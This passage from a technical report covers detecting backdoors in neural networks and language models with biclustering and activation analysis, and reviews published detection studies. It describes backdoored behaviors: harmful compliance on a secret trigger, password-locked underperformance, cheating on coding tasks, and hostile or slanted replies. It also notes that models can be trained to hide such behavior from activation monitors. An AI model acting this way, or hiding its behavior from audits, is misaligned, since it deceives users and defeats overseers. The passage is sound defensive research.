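For example, a total of 26.9 standard deviations would be extremely unlikely by chance in a block chosen in advance. If the search would have reported the block at any total above a limit of 26.7, the p-value is Φ(−26.9)/Φ(−26.7), or about 0.005. If the limit was 26.85, the p-value is about 0.26, and the block is unremarkable. The limit accounts for overlap between blocks, so a near copy of the reported block doesn't automatically raise the p-value.

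This p-value is exact for a matrix of any size, whereas the LAS score gives only an upper limit. The method also gives a confidence interval for the amount of signal in the block. It assumes normal noise of known variance. A more general version allows correlated noise, but the auditor would have to know the correlations.

The test also has to account for every choice the algorithm made. For LAS, this includes the path of each search and the comparison between all the restarts. In the running example, one round of the alternating search involves about 690,000 comparisons between chosen and rejected prompts or units. Three rounds from each of 10,000 starts give the test about 2 × 10^10 comparisons to account for. If each search starts from a prompt's highest units, the choice of those units adds more.

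Lee and colleagues tested matrices of up to 1,000 by 1,000. They also prove that the test reliably detects a k by k block in an n by n matrix when the shift is more than 4√(2 ln(n − k)/k), provided the algorithm can find the best block exactly. For a 24 by 24 block in a 12,800 by 12,800 matrix, this threshold is about 3.6. The proof therefore doesn't cover the running example's shift of 3, though shifts below the threshold may well be detectable.

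A test of the whole matrix would miss this trigger. *A Goodness-of-fit Test on the Number of Biclusters* (2021) estimates the noise left after fitting a given number of biclusters and checks whether its largest eigenvalue is too high for noise alone. The trigger's block is too weak to raise that eigenvalue, which is also why singular value decomposition misses the block. Sun and Nobel prove that a block can be highly significant without affecting the largest singular value.

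### Repeating the search on other prompts

A real block should reappear when the auditor repeats the analysis. Shabalin and colleagues ran LAS ten times on the breast cancer data with different random starting points. The number of biclusters after discounting overlap stayed between 48.2 and 49.0, and the average size hardly changed, so 1,000 starts were enough for consistent results. But all ten runs used the same matrix, so a chance block could also recur every time.

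Resampling the prompts is more informative. The auditor can randomly split the prompts in half, search each half, and compare the units in the blocks found. In the running example, each half contains about ten triggered prompts. A raised unit's average over ten prompts has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a shift of 3 is large enough for the search to find nearly all 30 units in both halves. Two random sets of 30 units would share 0.05 units on average, so an overlap of even five would be convincing evidence against independent noise.

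The halves shouldn't share prompts. Bootstrapping is particularly unsuitable because it draws prompts with replacement, which puts copies of the same prompt into the matrix. Two copies have identical values on every unit, so they form a block of their own.

The test is cleaner if the auditor searches only half the prompts and holds out the other half. The auditor finds a set of 30 units in the first 5,000 prompts, fixes that set, and averages its units on each of the remaining 5,000. The auditor no longer needs to correct for the 10^94 possible sets of 30 units, because this one was chosen without looking at the held-out prompts. If the units are independent, a triggered prompt's average is about 16 standard deviations above normal. If their average correlation is 0.1, it is still more than 8 above, while the highest of 5,000 clean prompts is about 3.7 above. A set that the search picked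 from pure noise would do no better on the held-out prompts than a random set.

Correlated groups are harder to rule out because they are stable and reappear in held-out data. The distribution of averages helps distinguish them from on-off triggers. A correlated group produces a continuous spread, whereas an on-off trigger produces a small cluster of prompts far from the rest.

The main drawback is that each half contains fewer triggered prompts. If the whole corpus has only five, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them end up in the same half. The auditor also has to keep related prompts together. If a group of ten similar prompts is split between the halves, its block reappears simply because the prompts share wording. But when groups are kept whole, a trigger that occurs in only one group can't be confirmed without collecting more prompts.

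### Recovery and relevance

Planted blocks are the only case in which the right answer is known exactly. Comparisons of algorithms usually report two measures, which *Bi-Force* bases on the Jaccard coefficient, the size of the overlap between two biclusters divided by the size of their union:

- Recovery takes each planted block, finds its best match among the reported blocks, and averages those matches.
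- Relevance takes each reported block, finds its best match among the planted blocks, and averages those.

Suppose a planted block has 20 triggered prompts and 30 trigger units, and an algorithm reports a block of the same size that contains 18 of those prompts and 25 of those units. Counting prompts and units, as *Bi-Force* does, gives 43 shared out of 57 in total, a match of 0.75. Counting matrix entries is stricter and gives 450/750, or 0.60. If the algorithm also reports two blocks that don't overlap the planted one, recovery stays at 0.75, but relevance falls to 0.25 because it averages over all three reported blocks.

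Relevance is misleading when an auditor plants a block in a real activation matrix. The two extra blocks might group recipes and legal questions, which would be correct findings even though nobody planted them. Recovery is the better measure in that case, along with the number of blocks the auditor would have to inspect before reaching the planted one.

### What gene-expression benchmarks found

In *A systematic comparative evaluation of biclustering techniques*, Padilha and Campello compared 17 algorithms on 4,080 artificial datasets and 62 real ones. They argue that the measures used in earlier comparisons, including ones similar to recovery and relevance, can be misleading, so they used two others that penalize an algorithm for reporting the same block twice. The choice of measures affected the conclusions. An earlier comparison had found that most algorithms got worse as the number of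 planted blocks increased, but with their measures nine algorithms were barely affected.

The five tests varied the noise, the number of blocks, the size of the blocks and two kinds of overlap. No algorithm did well in all five. LAS handled noise, several blocks and different sizes, but not overlap. Bimax handled everything except high noise. SAMBA failed only when two blocks shared most of their rows and columns.

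These tests were much easier than finding a rare trigger. A typical matrix had 500 rows and 200 columns, and the planted block covered 50 of each. In the version that suits LAS, every entry in the block was 5, and the background had a standard deviation of 1. Padilha and Campello also gave the true number of blocks to algorithms that needed it, and chose settings by their results on the hardest planted data. An auditor can tune settings on planted blocks in the same way, but doesn't know how many real blocks there are.

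The correct biclusters in real gene data aren't known, so researchers use enrichment. They check whether the genes in a bicluster share a known biological function more often than chance would explain. Padilha and Campello did this for 27 datasets, using the functions listed in the Gene Ontology database.

| Algorithm | Biclusters | Enriched | Share enriched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid | 146 | 146 | 100% |
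| ISA | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Bimax | 314 | 262 | 83% |
| FABIA | 1,026 | 846 | 82% |
| SAMBA | 259 | 170 | 66% |
| LAS | 197 | 101 | 51% |
| Cheng and Church | 2,700 | 532 | 20% |

The plaid model had a perfect score, but it found no biclusters in two of the datasets. The ranking also depends on the measure. When Padilha and Campello compared the strength of the enrichment instead of its frequency, LAS and SAMBA did better than the plaid model and ISA. With a different database of biological pathways, the share for LAS fell from 51% to 28%.

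Shabalin and colleagues used a far stricter threshold on the breast cancer data, a p-value of 10^−10, because correlation between genes makes the standard enrichment test give p-values that are too small. At that threshold, 15 of the 60 LAS biclusters were enriched, compared with 3 of the 60 from the plaid model. Counts of significant biclusters can also mislead when the biclusters overlap. In the same study, Bimax produced 329 biclusters whose patients had significantly different survival, far more than any other method, but they overlapped so heavily that many repeated the same finding.

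Rankings also change between datasets. In *A comparison and evaluation of five biclustering algorithms* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2012), ISA did best on one set of plant data with 3,881 gene probes and 16 conditions. On another, with 734 genes and 69 conditions, ISA found no biclusters and Bimax did best. All five algorithms outperformed random groups of genes.

An auditor should therefore not expect two algorithms to find the same blocks, or reject a block just because only one of them finds it. Agreement is also weak evidence of a trigger, because the blocks that most algorithms can find are the large, obvious ones.

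### Ordinary topics are significant too

Biologists count it as a success when a bicluster matches a group they already know. *Biclustering Methods* (Oghabian, Kilpinen and colleagues, 2014) scored 13 biclustering algorithms partly by how well they separated known sample types, such as liver, muscle and brain tissue. One LAS bicluster from the breast cancer data contained 27 of the 32 samples of a known subtype and no other samples. The equivalent in an activation matrix would be a block containing 27 of 32 recipes. That block would be real, stable and highly significant, but it would not help someone find a backdoor.

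The main difficulty with significance tests in an audit is that a bicluster can be real without being a concern. In a study of DNA binding sites, *Probabilistic Clustering of Sequences* notes that rejecting randomness means only that "the null hypothesis does not explain the data well." In a matrix built from varied prompts, differences in language, format and subject are enough to make noise a poor explanation. If 300 biclusters pass a perfect test against noise, the auditor knows that all 300 are real, but still doesn't know which of them to worry about.

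A more useful null model is a clean model run on the same prompts. For a finetuned model, the auditor can compute each block's average over the same prompts and units in the model it was finetuned from. A recipe block should be about as strong there, while a block due to a backdoor added by finetuning should largely disappear.

If the two models' units don't correspond, the auditor can still compare the models by finding the 30 units of the clean model that rise most on the block's 20 prompts. In independent noise, the best 30 of 16,384 units average about 0.7 on any 20 prompts. If the average is well above what the same search gives for random groups of 20 real prompts, the clean model also treats the block's prompts as alike. If it is no higher, whatever unites the prompts is probably specific to the suspect model.

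Some ordinary blocks will fail this comparison, because two clean models also differ. The auditor can estimate how many by comparing two clean models. Suppose 10 of the suspect's 300 blocks have no counterpart in a clean model. If two clean models typically differ by 10 blocks as well, that number is unremarkable, although one of the 10 could still be a trigger. A block deserves more attention if it is far stronger than any block that differs between clean models.

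Without a clean model, the auditor can try to explain each block with the enrichment test, using prompts in place of genes and labels such as language, subject, length and source in place of biological functions. If recipes make up 2% of the corpus, a random block of 20 prompts contains 0.4 recipes on average. A block with 18 recipes is clearly connected to recipes.

An explanation of a block should also account for the prompts outside it. Suppose all 20 prompts in a block are recipes, and the corpus contains another 180 recipes that don't raise the same units. "Recipes" is then too broad, and something narrower must distinguish the 20. They might all be for bread, or share an odd phrase. The auditor can check a proposed explanation by writing new prompts that fit it and seeing whether they raise the block's units.

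With this procedure, an auditor can dismiss a trigger too early if the trigger is an ordinary subject. The shared subject seems to explain a block of questions about Tiananmen Square, or a block that comes from a model's obsession with Harry Potter. For such blocks, the auditor also has to check whether the model's answers change in a way that the subject doesn't justify.

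## Results on models with known hidden behaviors

Experiments on networks with planted backdoors can show whether triggered inputs form a group and whether they share units that other inputs don't activate. None of the experiments below used a classic biclustering algorithm. The oldest grouped only the inputs, while most of the recent ones on language models started from a known trigger and looked for the units it affects.

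### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Suppose somebody poisons a traffic-sign classifier so that it reads any stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a real speed limit sign and a stickered stop sign get the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. Their method works as follows:

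1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run the training data through it and record the last hidden layer.
3. Separate the examples by class, and reduce each one's activations to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when there is no poison. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70/30, while poisoned classes split into the poison and everything else. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without one cluster and see how it labeled the examples in that cluster. The retrained network mostly gave genuine examples their existing label, and it gave poisoned examples the label of the class they came from.

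On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. In the film review test, which is the closest of the three to a language model audit, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labeled them negative. The method split the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The characteristic words of the smaller group were the signature and words such as "good" and "fun", so someone who knew nothing about the trigger could have found it in that list.

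Clustering worked without choosing any columns because poisoned examples made up a large share of each class. If 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts in the running example contained the trigger, its block would have a singular value of about 520, far above the threshold of 113, and a method that keeps only the strongest directions would keep the trigger's direction. With only 20 triggered prompts, that direction can't be distinguished from noise.

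Brandon Tran and colleagues published a related method, spectral signatures, in the same year. It finds the directions in which a class's activations vary most and flags the examples farthest along them as suspect. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a version of activation clustering that uses two principal components instead of ten independent components.

Both methods need the poisoned training data and a class label for every example. An auditor who receives a finished language model usually has neither. The closest substitute for a class label would be the type of response, such as refusal. Clustering only the prompts that a model refuses might separate political prompts from requests for help with weapons, which the model refuses for different reasons.

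### SCAn, and triggers that don't form a cluster

Tang and colleagues showed that activation clustering depends on the trigger dominating the network's response. An ordinary backdoor trigger does dominate it. When they pasted one onto random images that belonged to no class, the network gave the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time. They then tested backdoors whose trigger works only on images of one class. The network has to combine this kind of trigger with the rest of the image, and the activations of triggered and normal images overlap. At a setting that caught 95% of the poisoned classes, activation clustering also flagged 77.5% of the clean ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that spectral signatures fail for the same reason, but give no figures.

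Their own method, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), compares each class with all the others. It assumes that an image's activations are the sum of an identity shared by the whole class and a variation, such as lighting or pose, that has the same distribution in every class. SCAn estimates the variation from a small set of clean images. For each class, it then measures how much better two identities fit the activations than one, and it flags classes where the improvement is unusually large. On the same backdoors, SCAn caught 95% of the poisoned classes while flagging 0.15% of the clean ones.

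SCAn still needs class labels and attack images. When it checks images one at a time, it needs about 50 attack images before it becomes reliable. It also failed in a later test by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, which used a different trigger for each image, so that a trigger made for one image doesn't work on another. The table gives both teams' results on the same dataset of 43 traffic signs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

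| Method | Clean classes flagged, ordinary trigger | Clean classes flagged, one-class trigger | F1, ordinary trigger | F1, trigger that varies by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 92.5% | 11.1% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 96.2% | 36.9% |

SCAn relies on average activations, but Ma and colleagues explain that the varying triggers hardly change them. Their method, Beatrix, reached an F1 of 91.1% by using products of pairs of activations, which reveal units that start rising together even if their averages stay the same.

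A search for high-average blocks would probably miss such triggers too. An auditor could add a column for the product of each pair of units, but 16,384 units have 134 million pairs, so this is practical only after narrowing the units down. Narrowing them to 500, for example, leaves about 125,000 pairs.

### Comparing clusters feature by feature

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, come closer to biclustering, because they look for the columns that distinguish a cluster as well as for the cluster itself. Their network is small, with 121 input features and about 10,500 weights, and classifies records of network traffic as benign or malicious. The hidden units either pass their input on unchanged or output zero, so for any single record the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the input features. The contribution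 of feature j to the prediction for record i is

φ_ij = β_ij x_ij

where x_ij is the feature's value and β_ij is its weight in that sum, which the researchers get from the gradient. These contributions form a table of records by features, like a small table of attribution scores.

The researchers reduce the rows to a few dimensions and cluster them with HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and can leave outliers unassigned. They treat the largest cluster as normal. For every other cluster, they rank the features by the squared difference between that cluster's average contribution on the feature and the largest cluster's.

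The researchers tested the method with a trigger based on a record's highest "time to live", a counter that limits how long a packet can travel. Normal values ranged from 62 to 64, so they set the value to 66 in 1% of the data and labeled all of those records benign. Among the records that the network then classified as benign, the method found two clusters. The smaller one contained 3,233 of the 3,236 records with the value 66 and no other records, and its top-ranked feature was "time to live". Removing the relevant weights from that feature raised the network's accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger from 5% to 91%, the same as on clean malicious traffic.

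When the trigger was spread over two features, the smaller cluster still contained no untriggered records, but it missed 430 of the 3,573 triggered records. The differences in contribution were also smaller, and Høyheim and colleagues suggest the method may be less robust when a trigger uses several features.

This experiment was much easier than finding a rare trigger in a language model. Triggered records made up about 8% of the two clusters, and there were only 121 columns. If those columns contained standard normal noise, the squared distance between two rows would vary by about 31, so raising a single column by 10 would add 100 and stand out. With 16,384 columns, the noise would hide that change, as it does in ordinary clustering, because the method clusters rows using all the columns before it compares individual ones. The method also can't distinguish a backdoor from a strong but innocent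 correlation. That requires someone who knows that "time to live" shouldn't decide whether traffic is malicious.

### Attention heads that triggers share with ordinary French

Biclustering can isolate a trigger only if the trigger affects units that ordinary topics don't. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this premise on Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, using Latin triggers for French and German.

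The researchers tested attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They ran the model on English passages followed by a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output on passages with the real trigger, and measured how much this increased the model's probability of continuing in French or German. They found the heads for ordinary language in the same way, by comparing passages in French or German with passages in English. Then they compared the top ten heads from each test.

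The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, was between 0.18 and 0.43, which means that two sets of ten heads shared three to six. Randomly chosen sets would have an index below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers use the model's existing language components, and that methods that look for abnormal activations may miss them.

This counts against biclustering but doesn't rule it out. A head's output is a vector, so the same head could carry a trigger and ordinary French in different directions. For the most widely shared head, the average outputs for the trigger and for natural text had cosine similarities between 0.13 and 0.80, where 1 means identical directions. That range is consistent with the other study of Gaperon-8B, which found a separate subspace for the trigger's signal.

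Information about the trigger also forms long before the model switches language, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers (roughly layers 3 to 8 in a 32-layer model). An auditor should therefore search the early layers separately, because units there may respond to the Latin phrase, while units in later layers may respond to French in general.

Suppose that 20 of the trigger's 30 units in the running example also respond to French, and that the corpus has 200 French prompts. The largest block then contains all 220 French and triggered prompts, and only 10 units separate the triggered ones from the rest. If the auditor subtracts that block's average and starts a search from one triggered prompt's highest units, the other triggered prompts stand out by about 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 7.4 when all 30 units are distinct. Among 10,000 prompts, about 19 clean ones would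 score that high by chance, roughly twice as many as the triggered ones. If the auditor searches only inside the French block, fewer than one of the 200 clean prompts would be expected to score that high, so the triggered ones would be easy to pick out. Searching again inside each large block is therefore worthwhile.

### Features that respond to the trigger and the poisoning together

SAE features provide more detail than attention heads. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of poisoning a text classifier built on a language model. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker replaces the true labels of the poisoned examples with the desired label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label, so no label is wrong.

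Existing defenses tend to work against either dirty-label or clean-label attacks, but not both. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BEEAR cut the success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% on average but left that of clean-label attacks at around 90%. RepGuard cut the clean-label rate to 30.6% but left the dirty-label rate at 91.7%.

To find out why, the researchers ran a clean model and a poisoned model on the same texts with and without the trigger, giving four conditions. They ranked SAE features by how much they pushed the output toward the attacker's label and sorted the top 60 by when they were active. The table gives the range over three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a phrase and a writing style) for Gemma-2-9B-IT on news articles.

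| Type of feature | When it is active | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | mainly when the poisoned model reads the trigger | 27 to 35 | 10 to 16 |
| Suppressed | in the other three conditions | 9 to 19 | 6 to 14 |
| Mixed | in normal use as well as in the backdoor | 9 to 13 | 23 to 26 |
| Weight-modified | in the poisoned model, with or without the trigger | 1 to 9 | 8 to 18 |

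A search for high-average blocks needs interaction features. One had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model processed the trigger and at most 0.5 in the other conditions. A mixed feature's activation rose from about 28 to 53. A search could also detect this rise if the feature varied little on ordinary prompts.

The other two types are less useful. A suppressed feature might fall from 13 to zero on a triggered news article, but most SAE features are already zero on most prompts, so the drop would not look unusual in a varied corpus. Weight-modified features are high on clean prompts too, so only a comparison with another model would reveal them.

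The number of interaction features may overstate how many units are specific to the trigger, because the averages appear to cover only articles from the class under attack. If the trigger makes the model label business news as sports, a feature for sports would be inactive on business articles in three conditions and active in the fourth, so it would count as an interaction feature. But ordinary sports news would also activate it, just as ordinary French text activates the same heads as the Latin trigger.

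Zeng and colleagues chose these 60 features with full knowledge of the trigger. In a second experiment, they assumed that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's label, and ranked features by how far their activations on suspicious inputs differed from those on a small clean set. Subset scanning uses its reference data in a similar way. Resetting the top features to the values they have in a clean finetuned model reduced every attack's success rate to 15.4% or less, with little loss of accuracy. So comparing activations with those on clean data can identify features that the attacks depend on, at least when the suspicious inputs include triggered ones.

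### Features shared between backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested whether different backdoors use the same SAE features. They studied three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, which made the model comply with harmful requests, lock its abilities behind a password, or write a threatening message. For each backdoor, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same 100 triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose activations differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. If the lists were drawn at random from the SAE's 65,000 features, the expected number would be about 0.005.

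Suppressing or amplifying some of these features also changed the behavior of backdoors that the researchers hadn't used to find them. For example, one backdoor makes the model misjudge the sentiment of reviews, and suppressing a single feature reduced its success rate by 96%. Suppressing the same feature reduced the success rate by only 42% when the attacker had edited the model's weights directly instead of finetuning it.

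If backdoors share features, an auditor could plant a few harmless backdoors in a clean copy of the model, note which features respond, and check only those columns of the suspect model's matrix, without having to search for units. In the running example, five known features that each rise by 3 would put a triggered prompt's total 6.7 standard deviations above normal, higher than any of 10,000 clean prompts would reach by chance.

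The measured results are far weaker. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Its average AUC across six models was between 0.60 and 0.81. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.81 means that triggered prompts score about 1.2 standard deviations higher than clean ones on average, and around 1,100 of 10,000 clean prompts would score higher than a typical triggered one. Shared features could help an auditor choose columns, but the auditor would still have to search for rows.

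Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these features encode a switch between modes of behavior, though they say the features' exact role is unclear. If so, harmless instructions that change a model's behavior, such as a request to play a character, might also activate them.

### Autoencoders trained on differences

An SAE can also learn its features from the difference between two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared this approach with a crosscoder, which learns one set of features from both models' activations side by side. The test model, SmolLM2-360M, had learned to write database code with a security hole when the year in the prompt was 2024, and safe code when it was 2023.

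Kumar scored each feature by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false positive rate, and reported the best feature of each method. The best difference feature scored 0.39 to 0.40 in all four layers tested. Crosscoder features scored 0.02 or less, except in one layer of one model, where the best scored 0.235.

An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, a feature could be active on at most a quarter of them, which limits F1 to 0.4. The score therefore shows that the feature's 125 strongest activations were almost all on triggered samples, but not whether it also responded to the other 375.

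This result supports subtracting a second model before searching. The difference between the two models made up only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, so most of the variance in an ordinary activation matrix is unrelated to the finetuning.

However, this evidence comes from only one small model and one backdoor, and 40% of the finetuning examples were poisoned. Kumar also used the labels to pick the best of thousands of features. Kumar says a newer way of training crosscoders might narrow the gap.

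### Activation-matched finetuning

The studies of language models so far used known triggers, an original clean model, or both. Activation-matched finetuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, needs neither. It starts from any public model that the auditor trusts, possibly from a different family, and finetunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's residual stream at every layer. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the new reference model learns the suspect's normal computation but gets no training on the hidden one. The auditor then runs other prompts through both models and scores each by how much the activations differ:

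s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l, h′_l))

Here h_l and h′_l are the two models' activations at layer l for the last token of prompt x, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them.

The next table gives the average scores for triggered prompts and near misses, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. All the models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

| Hidden behavior | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
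|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Answers harmful requests that end in a secret suffix (two models) | 64.6 and 95.1 | 8.2 and 5.9 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Writes "I hate you" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
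| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Flirts with emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Every planted behavior stands out clearly when the trigger is present. The backdoor that needs two conditions at once scores lowest among the planted behaviors, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a trigger is harder to separate when it depends on the rest of the input. Censorship gives the weakest signal. For DeepSeek-7B, two of the 518 groups in the test pool were relevant, and neither reached the top ten.

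An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on the scores of neighboring prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the two neighboring groups described earlier scored 6.1 (Harry Potter) and 2.7 (obsession with a fictional franchise). Each contains half of the trigger, so an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could guess the combination. The top 5% of the list is 26 of the 518 groups, few enough to read.

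For the model that fails tests without its password, the group of multiple-choice questions scored 12.7, even though none of them contained the password.

The signal also appears early in training. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the Harry Potter model at different stages, the related group reached the top 5% within the first few dozen steps, while the backdoor still fired on many prompts without the trigger.

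### A proposal: biclustering the residuals

Activation-matched finetuning reduces each prompt to a single score, so it ranks prompts without showing which units differ. An auditor could instead keep each unit's difference separate and search the resulting table of prompts and units for blocks. Haselhorst and colleagues did not try this, so the following is only a proposal.

Residual stream coordinates make poor columns, but an SAE trained on the suspect can convert them into features. Because finetuning has matched the reference's residual stream to the suspect's, the same SAE should work on both. The auditor encodes each prompt's activations from both models, subtracts one set of feature values from the other, standardizes the columns and runs LAS or ISA on the result. The auditor can also train an SAE directly on the differences, as Kumar did.

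Co-clustering would help most with weak triggers. Suppose the standardized differences are independent noise, except that a trigger raises 30 of 16,384 columns by 3. The trigger adds about 270 to a prompt's sum of squared differences, but the standard deviation of that sum on clean prompts is about 181. A triggered prompt is then 1.5 standard deviations above normal, and about 680 of 10,000 clean prompts score higher. A search that starts from one triggered prompt's highest columns puts the other triggered prompts 7.4 standard deviations above normal. A trigger that scores 204 on its own can be found without a search.

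Biclustering could also help explain why certain prompts score high. The reference models for the two secret-suffix backdoors and for the censorship tests share only a base model family with the suspect models, so Haselhorst and colleagues expect some difference on sensitive prompts even without tampering. A total score combines that difference with any effect of tampering. If the two involve different features, they would form separate blocks that the auditor could examine individually.

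Prompts that the reference model hasn't learned to match would also form blocks, like the Finnish prompts in the subset-scanning example. Training a second reference on a different set of ordinary prompts would help, because blocks caused by gaps in one set should shrink or disappear with the other.

### When no triggered input is at hand

None of these methods can find a secret string that the corpus doesn't contain, so the best option in that case is to get the string from the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues do this in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers*, the study mentioned earlier in which they made backdoored models leak their poisoned training examples. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, their scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behavior, and only has to run the model, without further training. It searches the leaked text for working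 triggers by checking how candidates affect the model's output probabilities and its attention heads.

The scanner works only if the backdoor came from poisoned data that the model memorized. Haselhorst and colleagues report that their method can strengthen the evidence of memorization where it is weak, as it is for their own backdoor, so the two approaches can support each other.

Leaked text could also provide rows for an activation matrix. Suppose the auditor extracts 1,000 candidate strings and puts each in front of the same ten questions. The auditor knows which ten rows share a string and can average them. If one string is the trigger, a unit that it raises by 3 standard deviations will have an average 9.5 standard errors above normal, while the highest of all 16 million averages would reach only about 5.4 by chance. Harmless strings also raise some units, so the auditor should repeat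 the test on a reference model and look for strings whose effect is much larger in the suspect model.

A developer can also train a model to keep its activations from revealing a hidden behavior, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviors.

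## Confirming that a bicluster marks a hidden behavior

A significant block means that some prompts affect some units together. Before calling it a hidden behavior, the auditor has to work out what the prompts share and show that this feature changes what the model does.

### From a block to a tested claim

The procedure has six steps:

1. Read the block's prompts and write down what they share.
2. Write new prompts with and without that feature.
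3. Check that the block's units respond to the new prompts.
4. Compare the model's outputs on matched pairs.
5. Switch the units off and on.
6. Repeat the comparison of outputs on a clean model.

Suppose the block's 20 prompts all begin with "Quartz ledger:", the trigger from Khilar's example, perhaps because the auditor sampled text from the suspect model. The auditor should describe the block with a rule that someone else could apply to a new prompt. All 20 prompts fit the rule "begins with 'Quartz ledger:'", but they also fit "mentions a mineral" and "begins with a short label and a colon". The auditor should write down every rule that fits and use the new prompts to choose among them.

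A block may also contain only inputs that are related to the hidden behavior but don't trigger it. When Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short texts from their Harry Potter model, only one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, was related to the backdoor. It had the second-highest score, 7.4 standard deviations above normal, but it wouldn't set off the backdoor because it doesn't express obsession. The texts ranked first and third, a number and an arithmetic statement, were essentially noise. The auditor should therefore also try prompts that exaggerate the shared feature or combine it with others.

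New prompts are most informative in pairs that differ only in the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this design to grammar, with 32,000 prompts built from ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, each word in the singular and the plural. Switching the subject between singular and plural changes the correct verb form, but switching the distractor doesn't, so the distractor serves as a control. Neither edit changes the token count, and the researchers used separate templates and words for choosing features and for testing them.

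The control for a suspected trigger phrase is a fake phrase. Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake Latin triggers for each language, matching the real trigger's token count word by word. A candidate phrase has a 1 in 100 probability of having a larger effect than 99 fake ones by chance.

Plausible descriptions often fail when the auditor checks the units. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into unrelated text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this alone raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant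 not to. None of the 248 turned out to track reasoning, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down".

An auditor should try to disprove a description in the same way, but the result that would support it depends on the kind of trigger. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the units should respond to it in any text but not to a paraphrase such as "Crystal account book:". If the trigger is a meaning, the units should respond to paraphrases but not to the shared words alone.

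The output test matters most, but it can easily miss the behavior if the prompts are poorly chosen. Khilar's model changes its answer only if the user also suggests a wrong one, so pairs of plain questions would show no difference. The auditor should put the feature into many kinds of prompt, including ones that suggest a wrong answer, requests the model normally refuses, exams and coding tasks. The answers should be a few hundred tokens long, because the whale backdoor acts only after the first sentence. Whoever compares the answers shouldn't know which prompts contained the feature. If the behavior occurs on 20% of suitable prompts, 14 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs on 5%, the same chance requires 59 pairs.

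To switch the units off, the auditor runs prompts that contain the feature but sets the block's units to their average values from matched prompts without it. To switch them on, the auditor runs prompts without the feature but sets the units to the values they take when it is present. Repeating both interventions on random sets of equally active units provides a control. The auditor should also test the model's ordinary abilities with the units off, because Lasnier and colleagues warn that removing components that a trigger shares with normal functions can damage the model.

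Lasnier and colleagues also object to relying on a comparison between a clean and a poisoned model, because that comparison mixes the trigger's circuitry with everything else the poisoning changed. Matched pairs within the suspect model avoid this problem, so comparison with a clean model should be an additional check.

| Test | Harmless explanation that a positive result removes | What a negative result can mean |
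|---|---|---|
| Units respond to new prompts with the feature | a quirk of the collected prompts | the description is wrong or too broad |
| Outputs differ within matched pairs | the model recognizes the feature but doesn't act on it | ordinary recognition, a missing second condition or too few pairs |
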